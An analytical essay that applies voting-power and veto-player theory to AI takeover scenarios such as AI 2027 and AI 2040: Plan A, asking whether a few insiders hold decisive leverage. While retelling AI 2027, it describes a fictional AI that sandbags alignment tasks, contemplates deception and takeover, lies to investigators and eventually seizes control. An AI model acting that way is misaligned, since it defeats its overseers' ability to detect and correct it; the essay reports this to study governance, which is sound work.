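# Whose decisions AI takeover scenarios treat as pivotal, and who is left out

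## What makes a decision pivotal, and how to tell who held it

An AI takeover scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI systems could come to control the world against human wishes. Forecasters and safety researchers write such stories partly because a sequence of dated events is easier to dispute than a general warning. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to automate its own research. By September 2027 its strongest model is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Researchers at the company find worrying but inconclusive signs of this, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and humans stay in control.

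A scenario's branch point is the moment when it splits into different endings. In *AI 2027* the branch point is a vote by an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. A whistleblower, members of Congress, foreign leaders and protesting employees put pressure on the committee but have no vote. *AI 2027* warns in its summary that secrecy will leave a handful of company leaders and officials to make "pivotal decisions" with hardly anyone checking them.

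That warning rests on the insider premise, the assumption that a few laboratory executives, committee members and national officials hold decisive leverage over advanced AI. Decisive leverage is the ability to settle an outcome that no other actor can reverse in time. Other scenarios and plans involve different decision-makers, but not many more. In a later story, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong rivals, each only a month behind. A July 2026 plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) gives the central choice to national governments, with the United States and China agreeing to a slowdown that each can verify.

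If the premise is true, anyone worried about AI should focus on persuading perhaps twenty people, or on choosing them better. Otherwise, effort spent on courts, legislatures or company staff may be worth more than the scenarios suggest. But the premise is hard to test while "pivotal" can mean several different things.

### Authority, votes, vetoes and options

Suppose a company's board has the legal right to release a new model, but only with a safety regulator's consent. The engineers bring the board two release plans, neither of which includes a delay. The board approves one by a single vote, and the regulator agrees. The board had formal authority, and each director in the majority was pivotal because one changed vote would have changed the result. The regulator held a veto, and the engineers chose which plans the board considered. A newspaper could reasonably credit the decision to any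 of them.

The economists Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority depends heavily on who has the information. A board that cannot judge a technical proposal will usually approve what its experts recommend, which gives the experts most of the real authority even though the board keeps the right to decide. *AI 2027* describes an extreme case. Late in its race ending, the AI still needs human permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations.

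A participant can have a vote but no power over the result. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give the example of four jurisdictions that cast 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, where a majority is 15 of the 29. Any two of the three larger jurisdictions can form a majority together, but none of them can form one with only the smallest. The jurisdiction with 2 votes can therefore never change a result, and the one with 12 has no more power than the one with 6.

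### Counting decisive votes

Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965 proposed what became a standard measure of how pivotal a voter is. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) defines the Penrose-Banzhaf measure as the proportion of logically possible divisions of a voting body in which a given member is decisive. A member is decisive if she could have changed the outcome by voting differently while everyone else voted as they did.

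In a committee of ten where a motion needs six votes, a member's vote matters only when exactly five of the other nine are in favour. If four or fewer are in favour, the motion fails even with her support, and if six or more are, it passes without her. Each of the other nine has two choices, so they can vote in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and in 9!/(5! × 4!) = 126 of these exactly five are in favour. Her voting power is therefore 126/512, or about 0.25, and by symmetry every other member has the same power.

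A minority that votes together can come close to controlling a committee whose members have equal votes. Suppose four of the ten agree to do so, as the executives of one company might. The other six can vote in 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. The bloc needs at least two of the six to win, and if all six are in favour, the motion passes whatever the bloc does. So the bloc is decisive when two, three, four or five of the six are in favour, which covers 15 + 20 + 15 + 6 = 56 patterns. Its power is 56/64, or about 0.88. Each unattached member is now decisive in only 6 of the 64 possible patterns of votes by the bloc and the other five, so each one's power falls from about 0.25 to about 0.09.

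*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) offers another way to read these figures, based on how many outcomes are open to a voter. A decisive voter can choose either outcome, while any other voter faces the same one whatever she does. The expected number of outcomes open to a voter is therefore 1 plus her chance of being decisive. This number is 1.25 for an ordinary committee member and 1.88 for the bloc.

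By the same reasoning, if each of n voters in a large electorate flips a fair coin, the chance that one vote decides the result is about √(2/π) × 1/√n. In a referendum of 160 million people, roughly the turnout at a recent US presidential election, that is about one in 16,000. A member of the ten-person committee is about 3,900 times as likely to be decisive. This gap is probably the simplest argument for watching the committee and ignoring the public.

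These numbers are fragile, though, because power indexes depend on a statistical model of how people vote, as *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx 2002) points out. The usual model treats each vote as a coin flip. If 160 million people voted that way, the Yes total would land within about 13,000 votes of half about 95 per cent of the time. Real elections are hardly ever that close. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi compared the model with American and European results and found that, with n voters, the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n the model predicts. If the Yes share varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of five points, for example, a voter among 160 million has about one chance in 20 million of deciding the result.

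Coin flips are a poor model of committees too. If each of the other nine members has an 80 per cent chance of favouring the motion, exactly five of them will favour it only about 7 per cent of the time. If all nine vote the same way as the president, they never split five to four, and the tenth member has no power. The figure of 0.25 is a property of the voting rule and takes no account of who the members are. *Voting in the European Union* likewise notes that the index concerns potential rather than actual voting power. The paper adds that even a member with no influence is on the winning side half the time. Having voted for an outcome is therefore weak evidence of having caused it.

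Three further things are missing from the calculation, and all three matter for AI.

Whoever controls the agenda can influence the outcome of a vote. If ten committee members each vote by coin flip, a motion that needs six votes passes in 386 of 1,024 cases, or 38 per cent of the time, because a 5–5 tie defeats it. If the motion is to stop using a suspect model, the committee therefore stops it 38 per cent of the time. If the chair words the motion as permission to continue, that rises to 62 per cent without anyone changing their mind. The chair has even more influence if they can leave an option off the agenda altogether.

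The formula also leaves out the influence of shared information. It treats each vote as independent, but the votes of ten people who have read the same briefing are not, and whoever wrote it may have influenced several of them. This is a particular problem when the subject is an AI system's behaviour, because committee members will mostly have to rely on tests that the developer's own staff designed and ran.

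Finally, the index gives the chance of changing the committee's decision, which may differ from the chance of changing the outcome. A court may suspend the decision, a president may overrule it, or a rival may do what the committee refused to do. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, two competitors are a month behind OpenBrain, so a pause by OpenBrain alone would hold back the most advanced AI for only about a month.

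### Veto players

Someone who can block any decision can still score very low on voting power. Suppose that the same ten-person committee needs unanimity. Any member can now stop any motion, yet her Banzhaf score drops from 0.25 to 1/512, about 0.002, because her vote changes the result only when all nine others are in favour. The low score is correct if members vote by coin flip, since almost every motion would then fail even without her opposition. But it is a bad guide to how other people will treat her if they badly want something passed.

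Political scientists have a separate theory for this kind of power. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, George Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are veto players for ordinary legislation, though two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override the president. In a coalition government, each governing party is a veto player. "Veto point" is the broader term for any person or body that must agree before something can go ahead, including a company board or a licensing office.

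Many veto points make it hard to start something and easy to block it, because a single refusal is enough to stop a proposal. If three bodies each have an independent 70 per cent chance of agreeing, the proposal passes 34 per cent of the time. With five such bodies the figure is 17 per cent, although each is more likely to agree than refuse. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) describes the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. That set shrinks as veto players multiply, as their views move further apart and as each becomes more united internally. When it is small, large changes are impossible, a condition he calls policy stability.

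His account also covers agenda setters, the veto players who shape the options by putting a "take it or leave it" proposal to the others. An agenda setter will propose the outcome it likes best among those the others would accept. This power matters more when the others would accept more outcomes, and it makes no difference when no change is acceptable to everybody.

Tsebelis declines to say whether policy stability is good, because vetoes protect whatever policy is already in place. He expects many veto players to go with high budget deficits in a country used to them, such as Italy, and with low deficits in a country used to those, such as Switzerland. The same reasoning applies to AI. US federal law does not generally require a developer to obtain a licence before training a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). A company can therefore begin without the consent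 of Congress, while a federal statute to stop it must ordinarily pass both chambers and the president. If a licence were already required, the same institutions would make that requirement hard to remove. We therefore learn very little from hearing that a system has "many checks" unless we also know what happens if nobody acts.

When legislators cannot easily change the law, Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to become more active and independent because they are harder to overrule. A deadlocked Congress may therefore give judges and regulators more practical power over AI companies, though none of them has a vote in a story like *AI 2027*.

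### Four questions for every case

A decision is pivotal if the outcome would have been different had it gone the other way. Decisive leverage is a stronger condition, because it also requires that nobody else could have undone the result in time. Four questions distinguish the two, and they apply equally to fiction and real events.

1. Did the actor have a real choice? A legal right to decide is not enough if the actor saw only one workable option, or lacked the information to tell the options apart. Pressure is harder to assess. An executive who would lose money by pausing still has a choice. One who faces a binding court order has much less of one, though she may be able to appeal.

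2. Would the outcome have differed? In a scenario the writers can settle this by writing both endings. In real life nobody observes the other branch, so the evidence is indirect: what the actor had said it would otherwise do, whether others were about to do the same thing anyway, how close the vote was. Several people can pass this test at once. When a motion that needs six votes gets exactly six, as happens in one ending of *AI 2027*, every member of the majority was pivotal. With seven votes, no single member was.

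3. Could someone else have reversed it in time? This takes both the power to reverse and the speed to use it. *AI 2027* has its committee vote in October 2027, and in the race ending December is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of control. A court that can act in days could matter on that schedule, and a legislature that needs a year could not. Over a decade, the legislature might matter more than anyone.

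4. How long did the effect last? A two-week delay and a permanent ban can both pass the other three tests. The effect to measure is the difference from what would have happened otherwise, so a pause that rivals use to catch up may have a lasting effect on who leads and hardly any on when the technology arrives.

The insider premise holds only if the decisions of executives and officials last, and outsiders either fail to change the outcome or act too late. Showing that insiders often make pivotal decisions, which few people would deny, is not enough to support it. A case in which employees, a state official or a judge reversed an insider's decision in time, with lasting effect, is evidence against the premise, while a case in which they delayed something for a month and then lost is weak evidence for it.

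## AI 2027: a committee of ten decides

In *AI 2027*, ten people vote in October 2027 on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, the AI system that by then does most of the company's research. Events in the preceding months explain why hardly anyone else is in a position to decide.

In January OpenBrain holds back an earlier model, Agent-2, partly because its safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. About 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 federal officials know what Agent-2 can do. Ten of the 200 are executives and ten work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. China has several spies in the project.

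The Department of Defense has been buying cyber work, data analysis and research from OpenBrain since late 2026. In February the President considers nationalising the company, but his advisers from the technology industry oppose it, and he only adds security requirements to the defence contract. China then steals a copy of Agent-2. By May the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to obtain a security clearance within two months. Some foreign staff and people with suspect political views lose their roles or their jobs. So do employees who sympathise with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models only before external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about models that OpenBrain uses internally.

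By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are at work, each better at AI research than any human. Agent-3, an older model that helps monitor them, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company, is only two months behind, so Agent-4 stays in use.

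### From a leaked memo to a joint committee

In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns about Agent-4 for the first time. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress, now worries that the AI may be misaligned, that OpenBrain may have become too powerful, and that AI is taking jobs.

In AI 2027, the White House expands its defence contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, where several government employees join the company's leaders in managing it. This takes only an agreement between OpenBrain and the executive branch, with no role for Congress. The White House also considers replacing the company's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest.

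AI 2027 never lists the committee's members. The number ten comes from the 6–4 vote, assuming nobody abstained. The "several" government employees could mean three or five. With six or more seats, the company's leaders could outvote the government on their own, but with five they would need at least one official on their side.

In the AI 2027 summary, "OpenBrain decides" whether to carry on, but the full text gives the vote to the joint committee. A sentence later, the summary describes the deciders as OpenBrain and senior Defense Department officials, which suggests that the government's seats go to the Pentagon rather than a safety regulator. The two versions are compatible if the company has a majority or if the officials defer to it. Otherwise, the summary credits the company with a decision it shared with the state. The difference matters to anyone trying to work out whom to persuade,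 because OpenBrain's leaders answer to its board and the officials answer to the President.

### Two votes on the same evidence

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned. They see a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it.

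Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They regard both options as extreme and unlikely.

Neither side claims proof. The worried researchers think a serious chance of takeover is reason enough to stop, while their opponents want better evidence before giving up a two-month lead. The case for continuing also depends on a treaty being out of reach, which nobody has tested. China approached American diplomats about arms control in August, without result, and by October it has joined other governments in demanding a pause.

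The chief executive pretends to be neutral and, as a compromise, proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while proceeding at almost full speed. This is agenda-setting of the kind Tsebelis describes, although the chief executive is only making a suggestion. Members uneasy about Agent-4 can now vote to continue and still feel that the committee has acted on their concern.

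In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the document that sets out how Agent-4 should behave and retrains the model a little. The warning signs go away, but the misalignment remains. The safety researchers keep writing memos but cannot appeal the decision.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. "AI 2027" attributes this to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the leak, the backlash and the briefings all come before the story splits, so the committee that votes to race is under the same pressure. At least two members must vote differently in the two endings, and the plot doesn't explain why.

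The way the authors wrote the scenario explains this. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They then returned to the branch point and looked for the most likely route to a future in which humans stay in control.

The scenario also gives no rule for a tie. Since Agent-4 is already running, a 5–5 vote would probably leave it running. If so, one switched vote would have prevented the slowdown, but it would have taken two to stop Agent-4 in the race ending.

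Agent-4 keeps running at first after the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can no longer coordinate easily, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. The vote gives this enlarged team the time and access to question isolated copies about their past research. OpenBrain's leaders shut Agent-4 down only after the team catches the copies in contradictory lies.

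### What everyone else achieves

Plenty of people without a vote try to influence the outcome.

| Actor | What they do | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | Leaks the memo in October | The public learns of Agent-4, and the White House tightens its control |
| Outside evaluators | Find in July that Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, could help amateurs design a bioweapon | OpenBrain releases it anyway, relying on its safeguards |
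| The public | In July 25% approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove; in October 20% name AI as the country's most important problem | Adds to the pressure for a committee; helps to cause the vote to slow down, but fails to prevent the vote to race |
| Congress | Subpoenas officials, executives and alignment staff; many members want to stop AI | No law restricting OpenBrain; in the slowdown ending, a few payments to displaced workers |
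| OpenBrain employees | Protest against the plan to replace the chief executive | He keeps his job |
| Rival US companies | Ask in July for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain | Too late, because OpenBrain has the President's support |
| Allied governments | Hold summits in October to demand a pause | No pause; their close intelligence partners had won limited access to Agent-3 in August |
| China | Seeks arms control in August; in the race ending, offers major concessions in November | No treaty |

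The whistleblower achieves the most. Without the leak, the public would not have known there was anything to decide, and the executives would probably have gone on deciding by themselves. OpenBrain had purged safety sympathisers to prevent such a leak. But the leak only changes who decides and doesn't determine the outcome. Congress and the public likewise help create the committee in October, then wait for its vote.

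The employees may have had more influence than AI 2027 intended. If they had not protested, the White House might have installed a new chief executive, presumably with a seat on the committee. The existing chief executive proposed the compromise that closely resembles what OpenBrain does in the race ending. A replacement might have voted differently or not proposed it. This is speculation, since the text does not record how anyone voted, but one seat and one well-timed proposal could easily matter in a 6–4 vote.

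Two of the other failures depend on the President's support for OpenBrain. The rival companies fail because he has already sided with OpenBrain. In the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in November in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears that America could use advanced AI to bring down his government, and his own safety experts have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. The American public mostly supports negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he agrees. In the slowdown ending, the October vote is more cautious, but there is still no treaty by the end of the year. China wants a mutual slowdown in December and diplomats debate several options, but the two governments do nothing.

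No court issues a ruling in either ending. When OpenBrain decides in February to stay on good terms with the White House, a footnote explains that Congress and the courts cannot stop the company because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. AI 2027 takes litigation more seriously elsewhere. A plan from August to seize the rival companies' data centres would be a political and legal nightmare if their chief executives resisted. In the slowdown ending, the President carries out a version of this plan, partly because the chief executives agree not to sue. In March 2028 the committee expects a bad reaction from Congress, the public and the courts if it controls who wins the presidential election, which helps persuade it to give both parties equal access to its AI.

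These passages are hard to reconcile with the footnote. If lawsuits could obstruct the President in November, it is not obvious that they would be useless against OpenBrain in October. One possible answer is that a company has a clear legal claim when the government takes its property, while it is much less clear who could sue to stop a company from using its own model. But AI 2027 does not make that argument, and speed and deference would be problems in both cases.

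### Why the authors expect so few deciders

AI 2027 leaves outsiders out of the decision mainly because it expects them to know too little to intervene. The public is already months behind what AI companies have internally, and greater secrecy may widen the gap. A gap of a few months also matters far more once AI systems do the research. In the scenario, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week in September 2027, so someone whose information is two months old has missed more than eight years' worth. A senator who had carefully studied Agent-3-mini in July would have little idea what Agent-4 could do in October.

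Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, argues in *My takeaways from AI 2027* (2025) that open-source models would lag too far behind the leading systems during such a rapid transition to act as a check on them.

The AI 2027 summary adds that the committee members stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. This is a reason to distrust their judgement, but it doesn't show that the decision will fall to so few people. A larger group might have the same incentive if its members also gained from the race. The incentive also doesn't determine every member's vote, since four oppose continuing even in the race ending.

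Secrecy explains Congress's exclusion from the decisions better in early 2027 than in October. OpenBrain's memo becomes public within weeks, and Congress can then demand testimony from the people who wrote it. But by then Congress has only about two months to understand the problem, agree on a response and pass it over a likely veto before humans probably lose any chance of control. The premise in *AI 2027* that insiders make the pivotal decisions therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

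AI 2027 presents that speed as very uncertain, and says the progress it describes over 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. If everything from the vote onwards went five times faster, even the committee would barely have time to meet. If it went five times slower, those two months would become ten. A court could certainly act in that time, and Congress might.

### What is forecast and what is assumed

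The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes Kokotajlo predicting that AI will be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". The column describes the scenario as, in essence, rigorously researched science fiction. Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to different parts of the scenario.

AI 2027 is closest to an ordinary forecast in its story up to the end of 2026, because it could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its account of 2027 is roughly a median guess about what happens once AI speeds up its own development. By the October vote, the scenario also relies on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, a task it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

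The politics has less research behind it. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander names five supplementary forecasts that support the scenario, covering computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security. None of them is about how a committee, legislature or court would behave. The authors did run tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, so the political events are not pure invention. But they say in a footnote that they are not at all confident in the type of defence contract they chose, and that they picked one to keep the story concrete. That contract later becomes the legal basis of the Oversight Committee.

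The vote also depends on OpenBrain catching Agent-4, and AI 2027 says it is very plausible that a real company would not. Without the warning signs, there would be no memo to leak. The White House had other worries and might still have tightened its control, but the committee would have had no evidence against Agent-4. The outcome might then depend on an earlier, more routine decision, such as how much OpenBrain spends on checking its models.

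The AI Futures Project says the slowdown ending was harder to write than the race ending because the authors were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not endorse many of the other choices in either branch, and they think the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. The two 6–4 votes do not imply that the committee is equally likely to go either way.

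### Did the committee have decisive leverage?

The committee hears both sides and could stop Agent-4, and in one ending it votes to restrict the AI. But its information is poor, because all its evidence comes from OpenBrain's own researchers, who disagree about what the evidence means.

The sharp contrast between the two endings exaggerates the effect of the vote. Slowing down helps only if the alignment researchers then succeed, and AI 2027 is written so that they do. Suppose that racing is certain to end in disaster and that alignment work after a slowdown has a 30 per cent chance of success. A vote to slow down would then raise the chance of survival from zero to 30 per cent. That would still make it one of the most important votes ever taken, but the two endings make survival after a slowdown look certain.

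The case for treating the committee's vote to race as pivotal is weaker because the decision could still be reversed. The President could have accepted China's offer in November, and a pause treaty would have overridden the vote. Even in December, after OpenBrain had replaced Agent-4 with a stronger successor, humans could probably still have switched the system off. The vote was pivotal, but it did not become decisive until roughly two months later.

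By December, after the vote to slow down, the foreign company DeepCent has systems about as capable as OpenBrain's. OpenBrain can regain its lead because the President has used emergency production powers to shut down the AI projects of five rival American companies and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. Without that intervention, slowing down might have put DeepCent ahead, and its AI was also misaligned.

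The vote to race is permanent because nobody is left to reconsider it. The slowdown only briefly delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every field. It arrives by the end of 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending. The lasting difference is that superintelligence serves the committee's goals in the slowdown ending.

In both endings, whether the committee's vote stands depends on what the President does in November. He is as much an insider as anyone on the committee, so the story still fits the premise that insiders decide. But the last human decision that matters in the race ending is his refusal of a treaty, which he makes after talking to OpenBrain's leaders, even though most of the public disagrees.

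## AI 2040: Plan A, where two governments decide

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the President refuses China's offer of a treaty to pause AI development. In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which explores what could happen if an American president sought such a deal. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

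The six authors describe Plan A as a recommendation. They try to predict what would follow from a deal, but they don't expect one. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

The two governments therefore make the main decisions in Plan A because its authors want them to. Plan A is good evidence of who its authors think would have to make those decisions, but only weak evidence of who will make them.

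### From an election to a deal

The story begins much as *AI 2027* does, with power concentrating in the president and a few chief executives. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but it changes little. (Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes a real bipartisan proposal with a similar aim, which would make developers of the largest models disclose how they train them.) AI then becomes the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election.

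Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the next step in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). American officials conclude that they cannot control the situation while the race continues, and that slowing down alone would let China overtake them. The president proposes joint regulation to China, and China agrees. The authors assume that America is wise, but they try to make every other country behave realistically. They think China would accept because it too fears moving too fast, and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

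Alexander's account of how the deal is made doesn't mention a Senate vote. Kokotajlo compares the deal to US-Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. He told Rodriguez and Cox that it would not look like two governments signing a big treaty and going home. Such an arrangement might never produce a single document for anyone to ratify.

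### Enforcement and the default

Each country regulates its own companies and the others check that it does so, with no global regulator. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists what this would mean for the industry. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Anyone reselling chips would need permission. Data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they were running. Alexander compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which cover factories and pharmacies without creating a police state.

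American and Chinese inspectors would have access to data centres in each other's countries. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remainder would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt them at any time.

Companies would keep training and selling AI systems under a shared limit on capability. The two countries would raise the limit together until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on alignment.

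In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 keeps running unless a majority of the committee votes to stop it. Under Plan A, more capable systems require both governments' agreement, and either government can stop the existing ones, so deadlock favours caution. If researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely. But if either government leaves the deal, the default becomes a race again.

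### Who gains a role

Company executives lose the most power under Plan A. In *AI 2027* they sit on the Oversight Committee and control nearly all the information it sees. Plan A would require them to publish everything about their AI research except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dozens of companies around the world could then catch up. The public would also routinely see the kind of evidence that it saw in *AI 2027* only because an employee leaked a memo.

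China gains the most influence, going from a rival whose offers the President ignores to a joint decision-maker with a veto. Voters gain some too, since they choose the president who proposes the deal. When AI takes most jobs in the 2030s, they respond with a "citizen's dividend", a regular payment to everyone.

Other countries join, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. He calls their inclusion a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because none of them, acting alone, could do much with AI. They still have little say, though they are better off than the allied governments in *AI 2027*, whose summits achieve nothing.

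### Spreading power and keeping a way back

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A rests on four principles: buying time, making AI research transparent, spreading AI widely and keeping progress reversible. The first two are meant to produce the third. If nobody's AI is improving explosively and everyone can read everyone else's research, companies and countries that are behind should catch up, so no single company or president would control all the most capable systems.

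Reversibility is harder, because the world would keep building computers during the slowdown. If the deal then collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and go much faster than the race the deal had prevented. AI 2040: Plan A therefore proposes that if the deal breaks down, data centres built after it was made should be destroyed, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. To make this credible, some American data centres would be in Mongolia and some Chinese ones in Canada.

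Economic growth could also upset the balance. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese one by 100 per cent, so after ten years America's has grown about nine times as much. The countries therefore agree to cap growth and to keep AI-driven industry inside monitored zones.

The AI Futures Project argues that a race would concentrate power far more, even if the winner's AI were aligned. For some months, a tiny group or even one person would control the world's only army of superintelligences. Some of the options the AI offered them would amount to taking over the world.

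This is a strong argument against racing, but it is weaker against the alternative called Plan S, a near-total halt to AI development, because nobody would control a superintelligence during a successful halt. The case for preferring Plan A to Plan S has to rest on other grounds, such as the danger that a secret project would overtake a world that had stopped.

Under Plan A, dozens of companies might own expert-level AI, but two governments would decide how capable it could become. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that balancing power between countries does nothing to balance it within them. AI could still strengthen the Communist Party's control of China even if China never led the world.

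### Friedman's objection

Friedman's main complaint about the American side of the story is that the United States "is not a unitary executive machine". Private companies own the laboratories and data centres. Congress passes laws and controls spending, and courts hear property and constitutional claims. Federal agencies have overlapping powers, states influence energy and construction, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. A president who wins an election on AI still has to work through all of these institutions.

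He thinks the plan in effect gives each country the other's strengths: China's ability to direct industry and America's openness to independent audits. He also doubts that other countries would be as passive as the plan requires. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are all part of the chip supply chain, and each could demand something for its cooperation.

The objection about American institutions can be tested by going through the plan's main steps. The legal judgements here are approximate because much would depend on how officials wrote the rules.

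| Step | What a president could try alone | What would need Congress or could end up in court |
|---|---|---|
| Agree limits with China | Make a political commitment or an executive agreement | A formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate |
| Register and track chips | Tighten export controls under existing law | Licensing domestic buyers and data centres probably needs a statute |
| Let Chinese inspectors into private data centres | Ask the owners, or bargain through federal contracts | A general duty needs a statute; owners could demand warrants or compensation |
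| Make companies publish their research | Ask for it, or bargain through federal contracts | A general duty needs a statute; companies could sue over lost trade secrets |
| Pay for inspectors and the citizen's dividend | Move limited sums within existing budgets | Congress must appropriate the money |

On this reading, Friedman is right about nearly every step. Much smaller measures already depend on Congress. A 2026 discussion draft from the office of Rep. Trahan, a Democrat, would require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and would authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates AI. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the same centre at least $84 million a year. The first verification hardware for Plan A would cost billions, according to Rodriguez and Cox, though companies might pay for some of it.

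The dividend would be much larger. Alexander says it would start in 2033 at $25,000 per person. For 340 million people, that comes to $8.5 trillion a year, more than the federal government spent in 2025. AI 2040: Plan A expects AI to have made the country rich enough to afford this, but a president couldn't pay it without Congress.

Courts would probably be less of an obstacle than Congress. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so AI companies could have a serious claim if the government made them publish theirs. But courts usually order compensation when the government takes property for public use, which would make the plan more expensive without stopping it. They would be more likely to stop a president who acted without a statute. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks because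 Congress had not authorised the seizure.

The closest precedent for foreign inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The United States signed it in January 1993, the Senate consented in 1997, and in October 1998 Congress passed the law needed to carry out inspections. American institutions can therefore accept such a scheme, but the process took nearly six years. Friedman estimates that Plan A goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

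### What the authors have said in reply

Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not seem to have answered Friedman directly, though they have responded to similar doubts. They told Axios they know Congress is gridlocked, and Kokotajlo said it was still worth recommending what would be good to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of an ambitious recommendation. But they also present the scenario as a stress test of their policy, and Friedman's point is that a stress test shouldn't assume away the hardest part.

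Larsen (2026) concedes some of this in *Plan A*, where he lists American domestic governance among the areas that need more research. He says the team is especially uncertain about it, partly because it lies further outside their expertise. The reforms he thinks might help range from making it easier for the government to hire technical staff to amending the Constitution.

Another reply is that a crisis would change what is politically possible. Alexander argues that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape what follows. Kokotajlo's wartime comparison supports this, because it shows that a frightened Congress can act quickly. The Lend-Lease Act, under which America supplied the Soviet Union, went from introduction to signature in about two months in early 1941. But the cooperation Kokotajlo admires still depended on Congress passing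 a statute and appropriating money.

Kokotajlo has also changed his preferred order of events. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. This plan lets the United States act before negotiating with China, but it makes Congress more important because the first step would be domestic regulation. He made his case to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

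### Who could undo the deal

If the scenario's timeline is right, the president's decision in 2029 is clearly pivotal, since it delays superintelligence by a decade. But it is not decisive, because many people could reverse it. The Chinese government could leave the deal at any time. A president who took office in January 2029 would have to step down by January 2037, so at least one successor would have to keep the deal going, and several newly elected Congresses would have to keep funding it.

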